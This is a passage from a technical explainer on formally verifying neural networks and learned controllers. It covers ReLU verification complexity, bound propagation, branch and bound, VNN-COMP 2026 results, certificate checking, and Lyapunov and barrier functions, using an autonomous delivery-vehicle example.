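Each ReLU is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, giving zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, and standard software can quickly check a linear requirement. However, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that n ReLUs can require 2^n separate checks, one for each combination of states. The field's best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, five outputs that determine the turn advice, and 300 ReLUs. One such network could therefore require 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, checks.

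Guy Katz and colleagues, who introduced an early verifier in *Reluplex* (2017), proved that the problem is *NP-complete*. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, here a counterexample, and that a fast method for finding solutions would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Both "quickly" and "fast" mean that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

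A benchmark by Edoardo Manino makes the connection concrete. In Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, he describes turning instances of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one way to encode this clause is

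ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r),

which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The formula has a solution exactly if some input of zeros and ones makes all these ReLUs zero. Another part of the network must exclude fractions. For example, ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. A fast verifier for all such networks would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

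Many researchers used to make a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (October 2026) published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Network verification is still NP-complete, since that result never depended on the hypothesis, and whether any NP-complete problem has a fast method is still open. However, any lower bound on verification time that assumed the hypothesis is no longer supported. The refutation does not in itself provide a faster verifier, because Manino's construction turns formulas into networks, and using a faster 3-SAT algorithm for verification would require turning networks into sufficiently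 small formulas.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. Reluplex first ignores the ReLUs and solves only the linear part of the problem. It then repairs mismatches between the ReLUs' inputs and outputs, and considers the active and inactive cases separately only where repair is not enough. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many problems need no such split. Reluplex let Katz and colleagues handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. Their checks of ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the winner needed less than three seconds for most of them.

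### Bounding the output

Modern verifiers avoid most of the 2^n combinations by calculating limits on the output that hold for many combinations at once. A small network shows how:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

Suppose y is the delivery vehicle's brake command, with 1 for full braking, and the brake hardware misreads any command above 1.5. The requirement is y ≤ 1.5. The network meets it because y rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. A verifier has to establish this without drawing the graph, because drawing one is impossible for a network with thousands of inputs.

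*Interval bounds* follow the smallest and largest possible values through the network. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The difference therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the requirement, because 2 exceeds 1.5. An output of 2 would need x = 2 in the first ReLU and x ≤ 1 in the second, which is impossible because both receive the same x, but the interval calculation doesn't take this into account.

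*Linear bounds* keep that connection by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. Here x is never negative, so ReLU(x) is simply x. The other ReLU can be active or inactive, but any line α(x − 1) with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below it. Subtracting this line from x gives

y ≤ x − α(x − 1),

and the right-hand side is never more than 2 − α on the range from 0 to 2. With slope 0, the bound is 2, no better than before. With slope 0.5, it is 1.5, which is just enough, and with slope 1 it is 1, the true maximum. For the lower limit, the line x/2 lies on or above ReLU(x − 1) throughout the range, so y ≥ x/2 ≥ 0.

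α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, adjusts these slopes (the α in its name) step by step to tighten the bounds. In a network with many layers, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up, and often no choice of slopes makes the bounds tight enough.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to prove the requirement, the verifier can divide the problem into cases and calculate new bounds for each. It discards every case in which the bounds prove the requirement and divides the others again. This method, called *branch and bound*, stops when no cases are left, the verifier finds a counterexample or time runs out.

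The example splits naturally at x = 1, where the second ReLU switches on. When x is at most 1, that ReLU is zero and y = x, which lies between 0 and 1. When x is at least 1, both ReLUs are active and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Together the two cases give the true range, [0, 1], which proves the requirement.

| Method | Range calculated for y | Proves y ≤ 1.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, no split | −1 to 2 | No |
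| Linear bounds with slope 0, no split | 0 to 2 | No |
| Linear bounds with slope 1, no split | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Intervals, split at x = 1 | 0 to 1 on the left, 0 to 2 on the right | No |
| Linear bounds, split at x = 1 | 0 to 1 on the left, exactly 1 on the right | Yes |

Intervals would succeed after one more split, because they give 0.5 to 1.5 on each half of the right-hand case. Splitting the inputs works well for a network with one or five inputs, but halving the range of each of 3,072 brightness values once produces 2^3072 pieces. For larger networks, verifiers therefore usually split on whether a ReLU is active. PyRAT, for instance, splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of large ones. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a technique for including these assumptions about ReLUs when calculating the bounds. The tool does much of this work on graphics processors.

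For ReLU networks, the method would always reach an answer given unlimited time and exact arithmetic, because a network with every ReLU fixed is linear and leaves no gap, but in the worst case it must still check 2^n cases. Many tools first search for counterexamples, because finding one makes a proof attempt unnecessary. They often use projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation and returns it to the allowed set whenever it leaves.

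### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. An *instance* is one network with one requirement and a time limit, and a *benchmark* is a set of related instances. The 2026 edition had 3,618 instances, with 3,373 in the regular track and 245 in an extended track for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include. The organisers ran all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scored nothing. The organisers rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which made 2,400 the highest possible total in the regular track.

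| Place | Tool | Score | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
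| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN had also won the previous year, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked only seven tools. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, without any branching. It solved 46 per cent of the regular instances, against 94 per cent for the winner.

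The winner's 94 per cent depends heavily on the choice of problems. Almost a third of the regular instances come from one benchmark of small text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of those instances. The next table compares 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks by size and by the share of instances α,β-CROWN left unsolved.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Instances | Unsolved |
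|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability of a controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 0% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 0% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 0% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 38.5% |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 180 | 15.6% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 20% |
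| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 20% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 11.5% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 0% |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 4.8% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0% |

In the other regular benchmarks, α,β-CROWN failed to solve 22 of 60 instances (36.7 per cent) on image classifiers chosen for their difficulty and six of 72 (8.3 per cent) on a small object detector. It also failed to solve one instance in the camera movement benchmark and one in the power grid benchmark, and gave one wrong answer in a benchmark designed to expose faulty verifiers. It solved every instance in the remaining eight regular benchmarks and all 245 in the extended track.

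### Why size alone misleads

The largest network in the table, VGG-16, has 138 million adjustable numbers, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its requirements. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller, yet more than a third of their instances remained unresolved. The input sets partly explain this difference. For VGG-16, they ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. If only one pixel can change, and only a little, most ReLUs stay active or stay inactive throughout, so few need to be split into cases.

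The kind of network also matters, because a *transformer* multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, so fixing the state of each ReLU does not make it linear. The benchmark also excluded every image for which a standard attack found a counterexample or a simple bounding method found a proof.

The Lyapunov benchmark is at the small end of the scale, with only 275 parameters. A Lyapunov function is a mathematical certificate that a controlled system settles down. The requirement covers whole ring-shaped regions of the system's possible states rather than the surroundings of one data point. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 80 instances. Each proved 68 and found counterexamples to the other 12.

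Two networks can even compute the same function and differ in difficulty. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's program Relusplitter takes a network and produces an equivalent one that is harder to verify. It does this by replacing ReLUs that never change state with ReLUs that do. A simple way to see that this is possible is the identity

x = 1 + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x).

The left-hand side involves no cases at all, while the right-hand side has two ReLUs that both switch at x = 1.

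Whether a network can be proved to meet a requirement can depend more on the requirement than on the network. A new version of VNN-LIB, the format in which competitors receive the requirements, can express requirements that compare two runs of a network. A developer can now require, for instance, that a closer pedestrian never leads to weaker braking. This is an example of *monotonicity*, in which a change of input in one direction must never move the output the wrong way. On ACAS Xu networks, the tools had proved 139 of the 186 traditional instances, but four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of the new monotonicity instances.

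The percentage of problems left unsolved also depends on how the problems were selected, so it is not a general failure rate for verification. Konstantin Kaulen, who designed the benchmark of difficult classifiers, first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it ran out of time on 5 per cent. He then deliberately picked many of the slow and unfinished cases for the competition, where 36.7 per cent of the problems for the same six networks went unsolved.

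Large networks can exhaust a verifier's memory because it must store bounds for every layer. Duong et al., in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, divide the task into smaller problems. The verifier proves a property of the output of one part of the network, then assumes it for the input of the next. If the assumption is too loose to prove the final requirement, the method refines it and tries again. On 140 requirements for seven networks, the method verified nearly seven times as many as the best existing tools.

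### Who verifies the verifier?

A verifier is a large program, and an error in it can make it "prove" a false claim. NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers show that such errors are a practical problem. On the text classifiers, it gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, for a total of 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 points and a benchmark score of zero. Some penalties had causes other than false proofs, and most of Agate's 955 came from a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

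Rounding is another source of error. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network performs millions of such additions, and different processors may perform them in different orders. Many verification methods treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the vehicle runs the rounded version. If the exact score is just above 0.5 and the computed score is just below it, the vehicle won't brake, even though the proof is correct for the exact score.

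A developer can leave a margin, for example by proving that the score is at least 0.51, but must then show that rounding never shifts it by more than 0.01. PyRAT includes rounding errors in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers must prove the software implementation of a network correct before using it in a safety-critical system. It examines tools made for verifying ordinary programs, which can account for rounding and other details of the code.

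Rounding also made it harder to judge the competition's results. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove the original requirement while another refuted the slightly relaxed version, and both answers would be correct. In 2026 the organisers required every submitted input to satisfy the input conditions exactly, and recomputed the output with one fixed version of the reference software. If the output counted as a violation only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool was not penalised, but its counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

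These rules still allowed contradictions. In a benchmark on adaptive cruise control with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and two other tools for 17 counterexamples each, so at least one instance counted as both proved and refuted. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline case can depend on how that software performs the calculation.

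Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But the competition counted a claimed proof as correct unless some tool produced a valid counterexample, so a false proof could go unnoticed. For example, SobolBox estimates a network's range from sampled inputs and an optimisation search, and its developer describes its positive results as unsound. The organisers nevertheless credited it with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice.

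ACT's results on the vision transformers are harder to judge. It received credit for proving all 200 instances, mostly in one to one and a half seconds, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

Some benchmarks test the verifiers instead of the networks. Manino's 3-SAT benchmark has 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, so the right answers are known in advance. SuperSimple got 14 wrong and CORA got one wrong. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN's only recorded error was on this benchmark. It gave 59 correct answers and Vibecheck gave 53, but the penalty for the error left α,β-CROWN with 440 points, compared with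 Vibecheck's 530. Developers can also check a verifier by running the network on sample inputs. Any output outside the calculated bounds reveals a bug, and ACT performs this check on itself.

### A verifier written by an AI

Vibecheck, the runner-up, raises the question of trust in a new form because its developers told an AI what they wanted instead of writing the code themselves. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created this "vibe-coded" tool, as they call it, over two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that the developers think may be new. Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, an older tool from their university, which came eleventh with 58 wrong answers.

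Vibecheck had no wrong answers in the regular track, a better record than the winner's. The organisers checked each of its 1,161 counterexamples, so this record is strong evidence that those are correct. It is weaker evidence for its 1,947 proofs, which are accepted mainly because no other tool refuted them. The same is true of proofs from hand-written verifiers. A user who cannot trust a program because of how it was written needs a separate way to check its answers, and such a check would work equally well for Vibecheck and for hand-written verifiers.

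### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can supply a certificate along with its answer. The certificate is based on Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, if no numbers satisfy every linear inequality in a list, one can always multiply the inequalities by suitable constants and add them to get a plainly false result, such as 0 ≥ 1. Finding the constants may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

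The certificate for the brake command has two parts. To prove y ≤ 1.5, the verifier assumes y > 1.5 and derives a contradiction in each case.

- For x up to 1, the network gives y = x. Combining y = x, x ≤ 1 and y > 1.5 gives 1 > 1.5.
- For x from 1 upwards, it gives y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Combining this with y > 1.5 also gives 1 > 1.5.

The checker must also confirm that the two cases cover every x from 0 to 2. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose the split or how many earlier attempts failed. But a proof with a million cases needs a million such contradictions, so certificates for hard problems can become very large.

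Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for proofs from Marabou, the verifier in Cofer's collision-avoidance example in section 1. The checker runs in Imandra, a system for constructing and checking mathematical proofs. LeanDojo's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* describes TorchLean, a framework with certificate checkers and a mathematical definition of limited-precision arithmetic, which lets a proof refer to the rounded calculation.

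Another approach is to prove the verifier correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for one component of the verifier VeRAPAk. Proving a whole verifier correct would take much more work, and developers would have to repeat some of it after each change to the code. Certificates avoid this repetition because the checker can stay the same while the verifier changes. The competition does not yet require certificates for proofs, but its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

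### The set of images that contain a pedestrian

Even a perfect verifier must be given the set of inputs to check. For ACAS Xu, engineers can write this set as ranges of five numbers. The vehicle's detector must give a score of at least 0.5 to every image containing a pedestrian, and nobody can write down the set of all such images. The set includes images of a child half hidden by a parked van and of a man in a dark coat in heavy rain, but not an image of a poster of a person. A program that could decide whether any possible image belonged to the set would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the developer could use it instead of the network.

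Researchers therefore prove properties for a smaller set of images that they can define, most commonly all images in which no brightness value differs from a given photograph by more than a small amount ε. The vision transformer benchmark uses ε = 1/255, one step on the brightness scale. This covers faint camera noise but not ordinary movement. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel to the side in front of a white wall, the values at the edge of the coat may change by 150 steps. With a larger ε, the set may include images so distorted that a person would not recognise the pedestrian either, so a counterexample among them need not be a mistake by the network.

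Networks often fail this limited requirement. The traffic sign benchmark has 45 instances, three images for each combination of three networks and five sizes of change. The most accurate of the networks recognises 96 per cent of German signs. In 36 instances α,β-CROWN found a change within the limit that altered the network's answer, and no tool proved that the answer would stay the same in the other nine. Results were better for the object detector, a simplified version of the widely used YOLO design that works on images of 52 by 52 pixels. In 66 of 72 instances α,β-CROWN proved that at least one of the detector's boxes would still identify the same object.

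Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this reduces its accuracy. In Kaulen's benchmark, one classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 correctly labels 83.5 per cent of test images of ten kinds of object. For 66 per cent of the images, the verifier could also prove that no change within this limit alters the correct label. When the same design is trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures fall to 57 and 35 per cent.

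Another option is to describe a physical change and calculate its effect on the image. The MetaRoom benchmark does this for a robot's camera moving in a room that has been measured in detail in three dimensions. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 instances and found counterexamples to six. But the camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which the delivery vehicle, at 8 m/s, travels in about a millionth of a second. The competition version also lets each pixel vary independently between its lowest and highest values during the movement, so it includes images that no camera position could produce.

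Text classifiers present a similar problem. The safeNLP benchmark converts a sentence and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers and draws the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier then checks every point in the box, though many points may not correspond to any sentence.

*Generative models*, which are networks that produce images from a few numbers, allow larger and more realistic changes. In the cGAN benchmark, one network receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs, and checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the first network. Since only five numbers vary, the problem is manageable even for networks with millions of parameters. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the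 21 instances, found counterexamples to 12 and left one undecided. In a related benchmark, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, and a generator uses the aircraft's position and heading to draw the camera's view. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of the 60 instances.

However, each proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. In the cGAN benchmark, the five inputs vary only over small ranges, and the network that estimates distance was trained together with the generator, so the two may share mistakes. A developer could collect new photographs and check whether the generator can reproduce them, but that would be testing again, with the limits described above. Suppose the delivery vehicle's developer trained a generator on thousands of street scenes, none of which showed a pushchair. A verifier might then prove that the detector finds the pedestrian in every image the generator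 can produce, and the vehicle could still fail to brake for a parent with a pushchair.

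## What can be guaranteed about a learned controller in operation?

The verifiers described so far analyze a single pass through a network, from a set of inputs to a set of outputs. A controller makes many passes a second, and each command changes what the sensors measure next. Suppose a network steers the delivery vehicle along its lane, and a verifier has proved that its errors never push the vehicle sideways by more than 1 cm per step. Whether the vehicle stays in its lane also depends on whether the effects of earlier errors shrink or grow. If the steering removes a tenth of the existing deviation at each step, a vehicle that starts in the middle never strays by more than 10 cm, because at that distance the correction cancels the largest possible new error. If the steering responds too late and each step enlarges the deviation by a tenth, the vehicle can be 57 cm off after 20 steps, even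 though the proof about the network still holds.

A guarantee for the closed loop therefore requires a *model* of the physical system, which is a set of equations that give the next state from the present state and the command. The *state* is the list of numbers about the system that these equations require, such as the vehicle's distance and speed.

### Reachable sets

The most direct method is to calculate the system's *reachable sets*: for each step, the set of all states it could be in. If none contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for the period the calculation covers.

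Suppose the delivery vehicle is 9.9 to 10.1 m from the crossing, is travelling at 7.9 to 8.1 m/s, and brakes at 4 m/s² without delay.

| Time (s) | Distance to the crossing (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 to 10.1 | 7.9 to 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.35 to 6.65 | 5.9 to 6.1 |
| 1 | 3.8 to 4.2 | 3.9 to 4.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 to 2.75 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 0 to 0.1 |

The range of positions grows from 0.2 to 0.6 m, but all of it lies short of the crossing.

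When a neural network is part of the control loop, engineers can rarely calculate exactly which states the system can reach, so they calculate a larger set that is guaranteed to contain them. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this with α,β-CROWN. The method treats the controller and the vehicle as a single function, calculates a box that contains every possible next state, and uses that box as the starting set for the next step.

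Any safety proof obtained this way is sound, but the boxes also contain states the system can never reach, and these carry over into the next step. For example, a square rotated by 45 degrees needs an upright box 1.41 times as wide. After ten such rotations, with a new box drawn after each, the box is 32 times as wide as the true set. If an oversized box contains a forbidden state, the engineer can't tell whether the system is dangerous or the calculation was too loose.

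### Lyapunov functions

Reachable sets usually cover a limited time. A *Lyapunov function*, the certificate of stability mentioned earlier, has no such limit. Named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, it gives each state x a number V(x), which works like height in a bowl. In the version that Li and colleagues use for systems that move in steps, it must meet three conditions:

- V is zero at the target state.
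- V is positive at every other state.
- V falls by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step.

For the vehicle in its lane, V can be the size of the deviation. If no new errors arise and the steering removes a tenth of the deviation each time, κ is 0.1 and the vehicle approaches the middle of the lane.

A verifier can check the third condition only within a chosen region, and one step might carry the system out of that region. Li and colleagues therefore restrict the guarantee to states where V is below some level ρ. For each of these states, the verifier must show that V falls and that the next state is still inside the region. The next state then has a lower V, so the same argument applies to it. This method identifies part of the system's *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the system settles.

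Li and colleagues also cover bounded disturbances. If a disturbance can add at most ν to V in one step, and ν/κ is no more than ρ, a system that starts below level ρ stays there. With 1 cm of new error per step, ν/κ is 1/0.1 = 10 cm, the limit found above. The vehicle may never settle exactly in the middle, but it stays within 10 cm.

### Barrier functions at the crossing

Stability alone does not make a vehicle safe, because a stable vehicle can come to rest in the middle of the crossing. A *barrier function* h deals with safety directly. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in forbidden ones. A common condition is that its rate of change, dh/dt, must always be at least −h. When h is 2, it may fall no faster than 2 per second, when it is 0.1, no faster than 0.1 per second, and at zero it may not fall at all. If h starts above zero, it therefore never becomes negative.

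For the delivery vehicle, a natural choice is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2b), with b = 4 m/s².

If the vehicle brakes at a rate a, its distance falls at rate v and its speed at rate a, so

dh/dt = −v + va/b.

At d = 10 m and v = 8 m/s, h is 10 − 8 = 2 and dh/dt is −8 + 2a. The condition requires −8 + 2a ≥ −2, so the controller must brake at 3 m/s² or harder. At the same speed, it must brake only when it is closer than 16 m, and it must brake fully at 8 m. The condition never requires more than 4 m/s² while h is at least zero, so the brakes can always meet it.

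The certificate's only condition is that the controller's braking never falls below the required value, so a network with millions of weights can satisfy it as well as a one-line rule can.

The certificate guarantees a margin of 2 m on the assumption that the brakes respond instantly. With the half-second brake delay, the vehicle enters the crossing at 4 m/s even if the controller commands full braking at once. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem, because the proof is valid under that assumption.

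Engineers can repair the certificate by applying h to the state the vehicle will be in when the command takes effect. At a steady 8 m/s, a vehicle 10 m from the crossing will be 6 m away by then. At that point h is −2, so the certificate correctly shows that it is too late to stop. With this repair, braking must begin 20 m from the crossing instead of 16. The repaired certificate holds only if the delay never exceeds half a second.

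### Training a network to be the certificate

An engineer can write down a barrier function for a vehicle with two state variables. For more complicated systems, researchers often train a neural network to serve as V or h. A learning program proposes a function, and a verifier searches for states that violate the conditions. If the verifier finds any, the learning program adds them to its training data and trains the function again.

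*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier as unintuitive but effective for Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and more complex certificates. The learner can be imprecise because the verifier supplies the final proof. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that the verifier is indispensable because training enforces a certificate's conditions only at sampled states, though they must hold everywhere.

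Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, which serves as the certificate of stability. They train in stages because starting both from random weights often fails. The controller first learns to imitate a standard controller designed for a simplified, linear version of the system. V is then trained to fit that controller, and finally both are trained together. Throughout the last two stages, a program searches for states where V rises and adds them to the training data. After training, a verifier divides the region into cells and calculates an upper limit on the change in V for each cell. The certificate is proved if every limit is negative.

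The design of the network can reduce how much the verifier has to prove. One of Ledesma Martin and Pauli's designs replaces negative outputs with zero and adds a small multiple of the absolute values of the state variables. V is then zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever the network's weights, so the verifier has to prove only that V falls.

Close to the target, the fall in V shrinks towards zero and becomes hard to establish numerically, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small neighbourhood of the target out of the proof. Under further conditions, the result can guarantee that the system ends up close to the target, but not that it converges to it exactly. For a vehicle in its lane, an error of a few millimetres would hardly matter. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports that verification is also prone to fail near the edge of such an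 excluded neighbourhood.

The systems are still small. Ledesma Martin and Pauli test their method on a path-tracking problem and an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright whose state is its angle and rotation speed. The Lyapunov benchmark in the 2026 verification competition had six input variables. According to Ladner and colleagues, the time limits for a benchmark may total at most six hours, so α,β-CROWN took at most four and a half minutes on average for each of the 80 instances.

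The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten divisions per variable, two variables give 100 cells, six give a million and twelve give a trillion. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of cells at once, and verifiers divide a region only where they need to, but neither prevents this growth. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) states that most methods for neural barrier functions also assume full knowledge of the system's equations.

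In these examples the controller also receives its state as a few accurate numbers, whereas the delivery vehicle depends on its pedestrian detector.

### Combining proofs with tests

When developers cannot prove the whole loop safe, they can prove some parts and test the rest. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such evidence into a lower bound on the probability that the system meets its specification, and sets out the result as an assurance case. Engineers describe the system's possible surroundings in a programming language called Scenic, and the tool simulates scenes drawn at random from that description. Engineers also give each component a *contract*, which states what the component guarantees under certain assumptions.

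Their main example is an emergency braking system that must keep its distance from the car in front. It measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. If the true distance is 20 m and the readings are 19.8, 20.3 and 35 m, the median is 20.3 m, which is off by only 0.3 m despite the faulty camera reading. In general, if two of the three readings are within a given error of the true distance, the median is too. The manufacturers guarantee the accuracy of the radar and the laser under stated conditions, so in those conditions Vin and colleagues can prove that the distance estimate is accurate without knowing anything about the camera's neural network.

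These conditions cover 35 per cent of the scenes, and the tool runs all its simulations on the other 65 per cent. After eight hours, it shows that the system keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59 per cent. Testing the whole system for the same time without the sensor guarantees shows a probability of at least 91.55 per cent, which the combined method exceeds within 15 minutes.

Both figures hold with 99.8 per cent confidence, which means that if researchers repeated the whole procedure many times, the calculated limit would be correct in at least 99.8 per cent of cases. This confidence is the product of 99.9 per cent for the tests and 99.9 per cent for an assumption about the brakes. Vin and colleagues assume, without testing it themselves, that full braking slows the car as much as expected at least 99 per cent of the time. Their method therefore cannot give a result above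 99 per cent, however well the sensors perform.

A lower limit of 94.59 per cent on reliability allows failure in about one encounter in 18, which would be unacceptable at a crossing. The true failure rate may be much lower, but a developer needs about 6,900 simulated runs without failure to establish 99.9 per cent reliability with 99.9 per cent confidence.

The result also depends on how often the engineers expect each condition to occur. Suppose tests show that the system succeeds in at least 93 per cent of scenes outside the sensors' guaranteed conditions. If those scenes make up 65 per cent of driving, the lower bound on overall success is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.93, or about 95.5 per cent. If they make up 90 per cent in winter, the bound for the same vehicle falls to 93.7 per cent.

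The figures Vin and colleagues obtained for a simulated drone flying along a wall in wind were higher, at 99.81 per cent with the combined method and 99.61 per cent with testing alone. Writing the proofs for the braking system by hand took considerable time, but Claude Code wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. Using Claude Code did not weaken the guarantee, because ScenicProver itself generates the statements to be proved and the proof assistant Lean checks the proofs.

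The guarantees cover only the simulated systems, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. In the braking example, the simulated camera outputs the true distance plus a small random error, so the result provides no evidence about how well a real detector would pick out someone in a dark coat in the rain.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

The assumptions behind a proof can fail in operation, so developers also protect systems while they are running. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) contrasts runtime monitors with most formal methods, which engineers apply before a system operates. A monitor has an easier task than a verifier because it checks only the run in progress. If its sensor readings are correct, it can detect every violation of the condition it checks, but it may do so too late.

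A monitor that raises the alarm when the vehicle enters an occupied crossing is accurate, but too late to be useful. A better monitor tracks the barrier function h and reacts before h becomes negative. For a vehicle travelling at 8 m/s, it could react as late as 8 m from the crossing if there were no delay. A half-second delay increases that distance to 12 m. If the monitor checks only ten times a second, the vehicle can travel another 0.8 m between checks, which increases the distance to 12.8 m.

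Monitors can also check whether the assumptions of a proof hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) studies such monitors. The delivery vehicle could measure its braking delay each time it brakes and raise an alarm if the delay exceeds half a second. But a monitor that relies on the same faulty detector as the controller will miss the same pedestrian.

The *Simplex* design adds a simple, verified backup controller to the monitor. A complex, unverified controller drives the vehicle in normal conditions, and a decision module switches to the backup when the vehicle approaches the edge of the states from which it can be kept safe. According to *GURU* (2026), engineers have applied this pattern to aircraft flight control and spacecraft. At the crossing, the backup controller would brake fully, and the switch would have to happen by 12.8 m.

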